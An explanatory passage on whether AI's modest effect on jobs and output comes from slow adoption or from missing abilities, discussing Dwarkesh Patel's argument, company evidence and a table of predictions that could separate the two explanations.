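The level of spending can also mislead in the other direction. At $856 a month, a developer uses about $10,000 of AI a year. Suppose the developer costs the company $200,000 a year. If AI makes the developer 46% more productive, the extra work is worth $92,000, about nine times what the company pays for the AI. If the extra work is features no customer wants, it is worth nothing, but the company still pays the same $10,000.

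### Delay or missing abilities

AI agents can complete a large share of professional tasks in tests, but AI's effects on jobs and output are still modest. One explanation is that firms take a long time to adopt new technology and reorganise around it. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in 2025 that this explanation is mostly an excuse for what the models can't do.

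Patel's argument starts from how easily companies hire people. A wholesaler can hire a bookkeeper next week without rebuilding its records or redesigning its office. An AI that worked like a person should be even easier to bring in, because it could read all the company's documents in minutes and copies could share what they learned. It should also be less risky. A bad job candidate can look much like a good one, but an employer could test one copy of an AI before using a thousand more. Knowledge workers around the world earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so employers would have a huge incentive to use such an AI. Patel concludes that AI companies earn far less than that because their models can't yet do what those workers do. He thinks the most important missing ability is learning on the job.

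Adoption is slow partly because AI lacks abilities that human workers have, so slow adoption and missing abilities overlap as explanations. The wholesaler had to connect its accounting software to its bank records and check it for months because the software could not do the job without that help. A person would have asked a colleague for the password and worked out the rest. This is a good argument against the idea that human-level AI workers already exist and firms have failed to notice them.

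But weak impact doesn't show that AI lacks *most* of the abilities it needs, because a few leftover tasks can be enough to keep a worker in the job. Taking on new employees is also less simple than Patel suggests. They have a legal status, a reputation to protect and a body, and they can be held responsible for mistakes. Some employers would hesitate to use an AI without these things even if its work were perfect. A shortage of computing power could also keep the number of AI workers low or their price high.

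Companies that already use AI heavily provide the best evidence for Patel's view, because they have mostly overcome the reluctance to adopt it. Anthropic's employees understand Claude, want it to succeed and can get as much help with it as anyone, yet the company's agents still spend most of their time waiting for people. In Anthropic's survey, some respondents named tasks they thought AI would never do, and they most often said that it lacked judgement and awareness of context, both of which a new employee gradually acquires.

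The evidence from He and colleagues' company supports the other side more. The company had unlimited AI tools, but most of the gain came with accumulated use, which suggests that people needed time to learn to work with them. Output rose by about 44% in newer collections of code and by 12% in older ones, as one would expect if old systems hold AI back. People also stopped reviewing many changes, and this did no visible harm, so some of the earlier checking may have been habit.

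The models improved during the same months, and the company's records did not show which model each developer was using, so He and colleagues could not tell how much of the gain came from practice and how much from better AI. When they tested a made-up model release in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real releases. Demirer and colleagues similarly cannot tell whether the apps that nobody used are bad or people need more time to find them.

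Better data could separate the two explanations, because they lead to different predictions.

| What researchers could observe | If delay is the main cause | If missing abilities are the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| The same people use the same model for two years | Output keeps rising | Output soon levels off |
| Experienced users get a better model | Little changes at first | Output jumps |
| New firms organise everything around AI | They need far fewer workers than older rivals | They need nearly as many |
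| Records show why people step in | Mostly for permission, access or habit | Mostly because the AI made a mistake or lacked context |

Some of this information should be easy to collect. Developers of AI tools know which model handled each request, and they could tell researchers without revealing the request's contents. The Census supplement already asks businesses that do not use AI why they don't. Companies could also ask employees to choose a reason each time they take over from an agent, though people may say they are correcting a mistake when they just prefer to do the task their own way.

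The most convincing evidence would come from an experiment in which a large company randomly chose half its accounts offices to receive each new model while the others kept the old one for a year, with the same training and access to records. Researchers would compare how many people each office needed and whether its accounts were right and on time. If the offices with the new model did better immediately, that would mean the old model had lacked some ability the work required, whereas equal improvement in both groups would mean the offices had mainly needed time to adapt.
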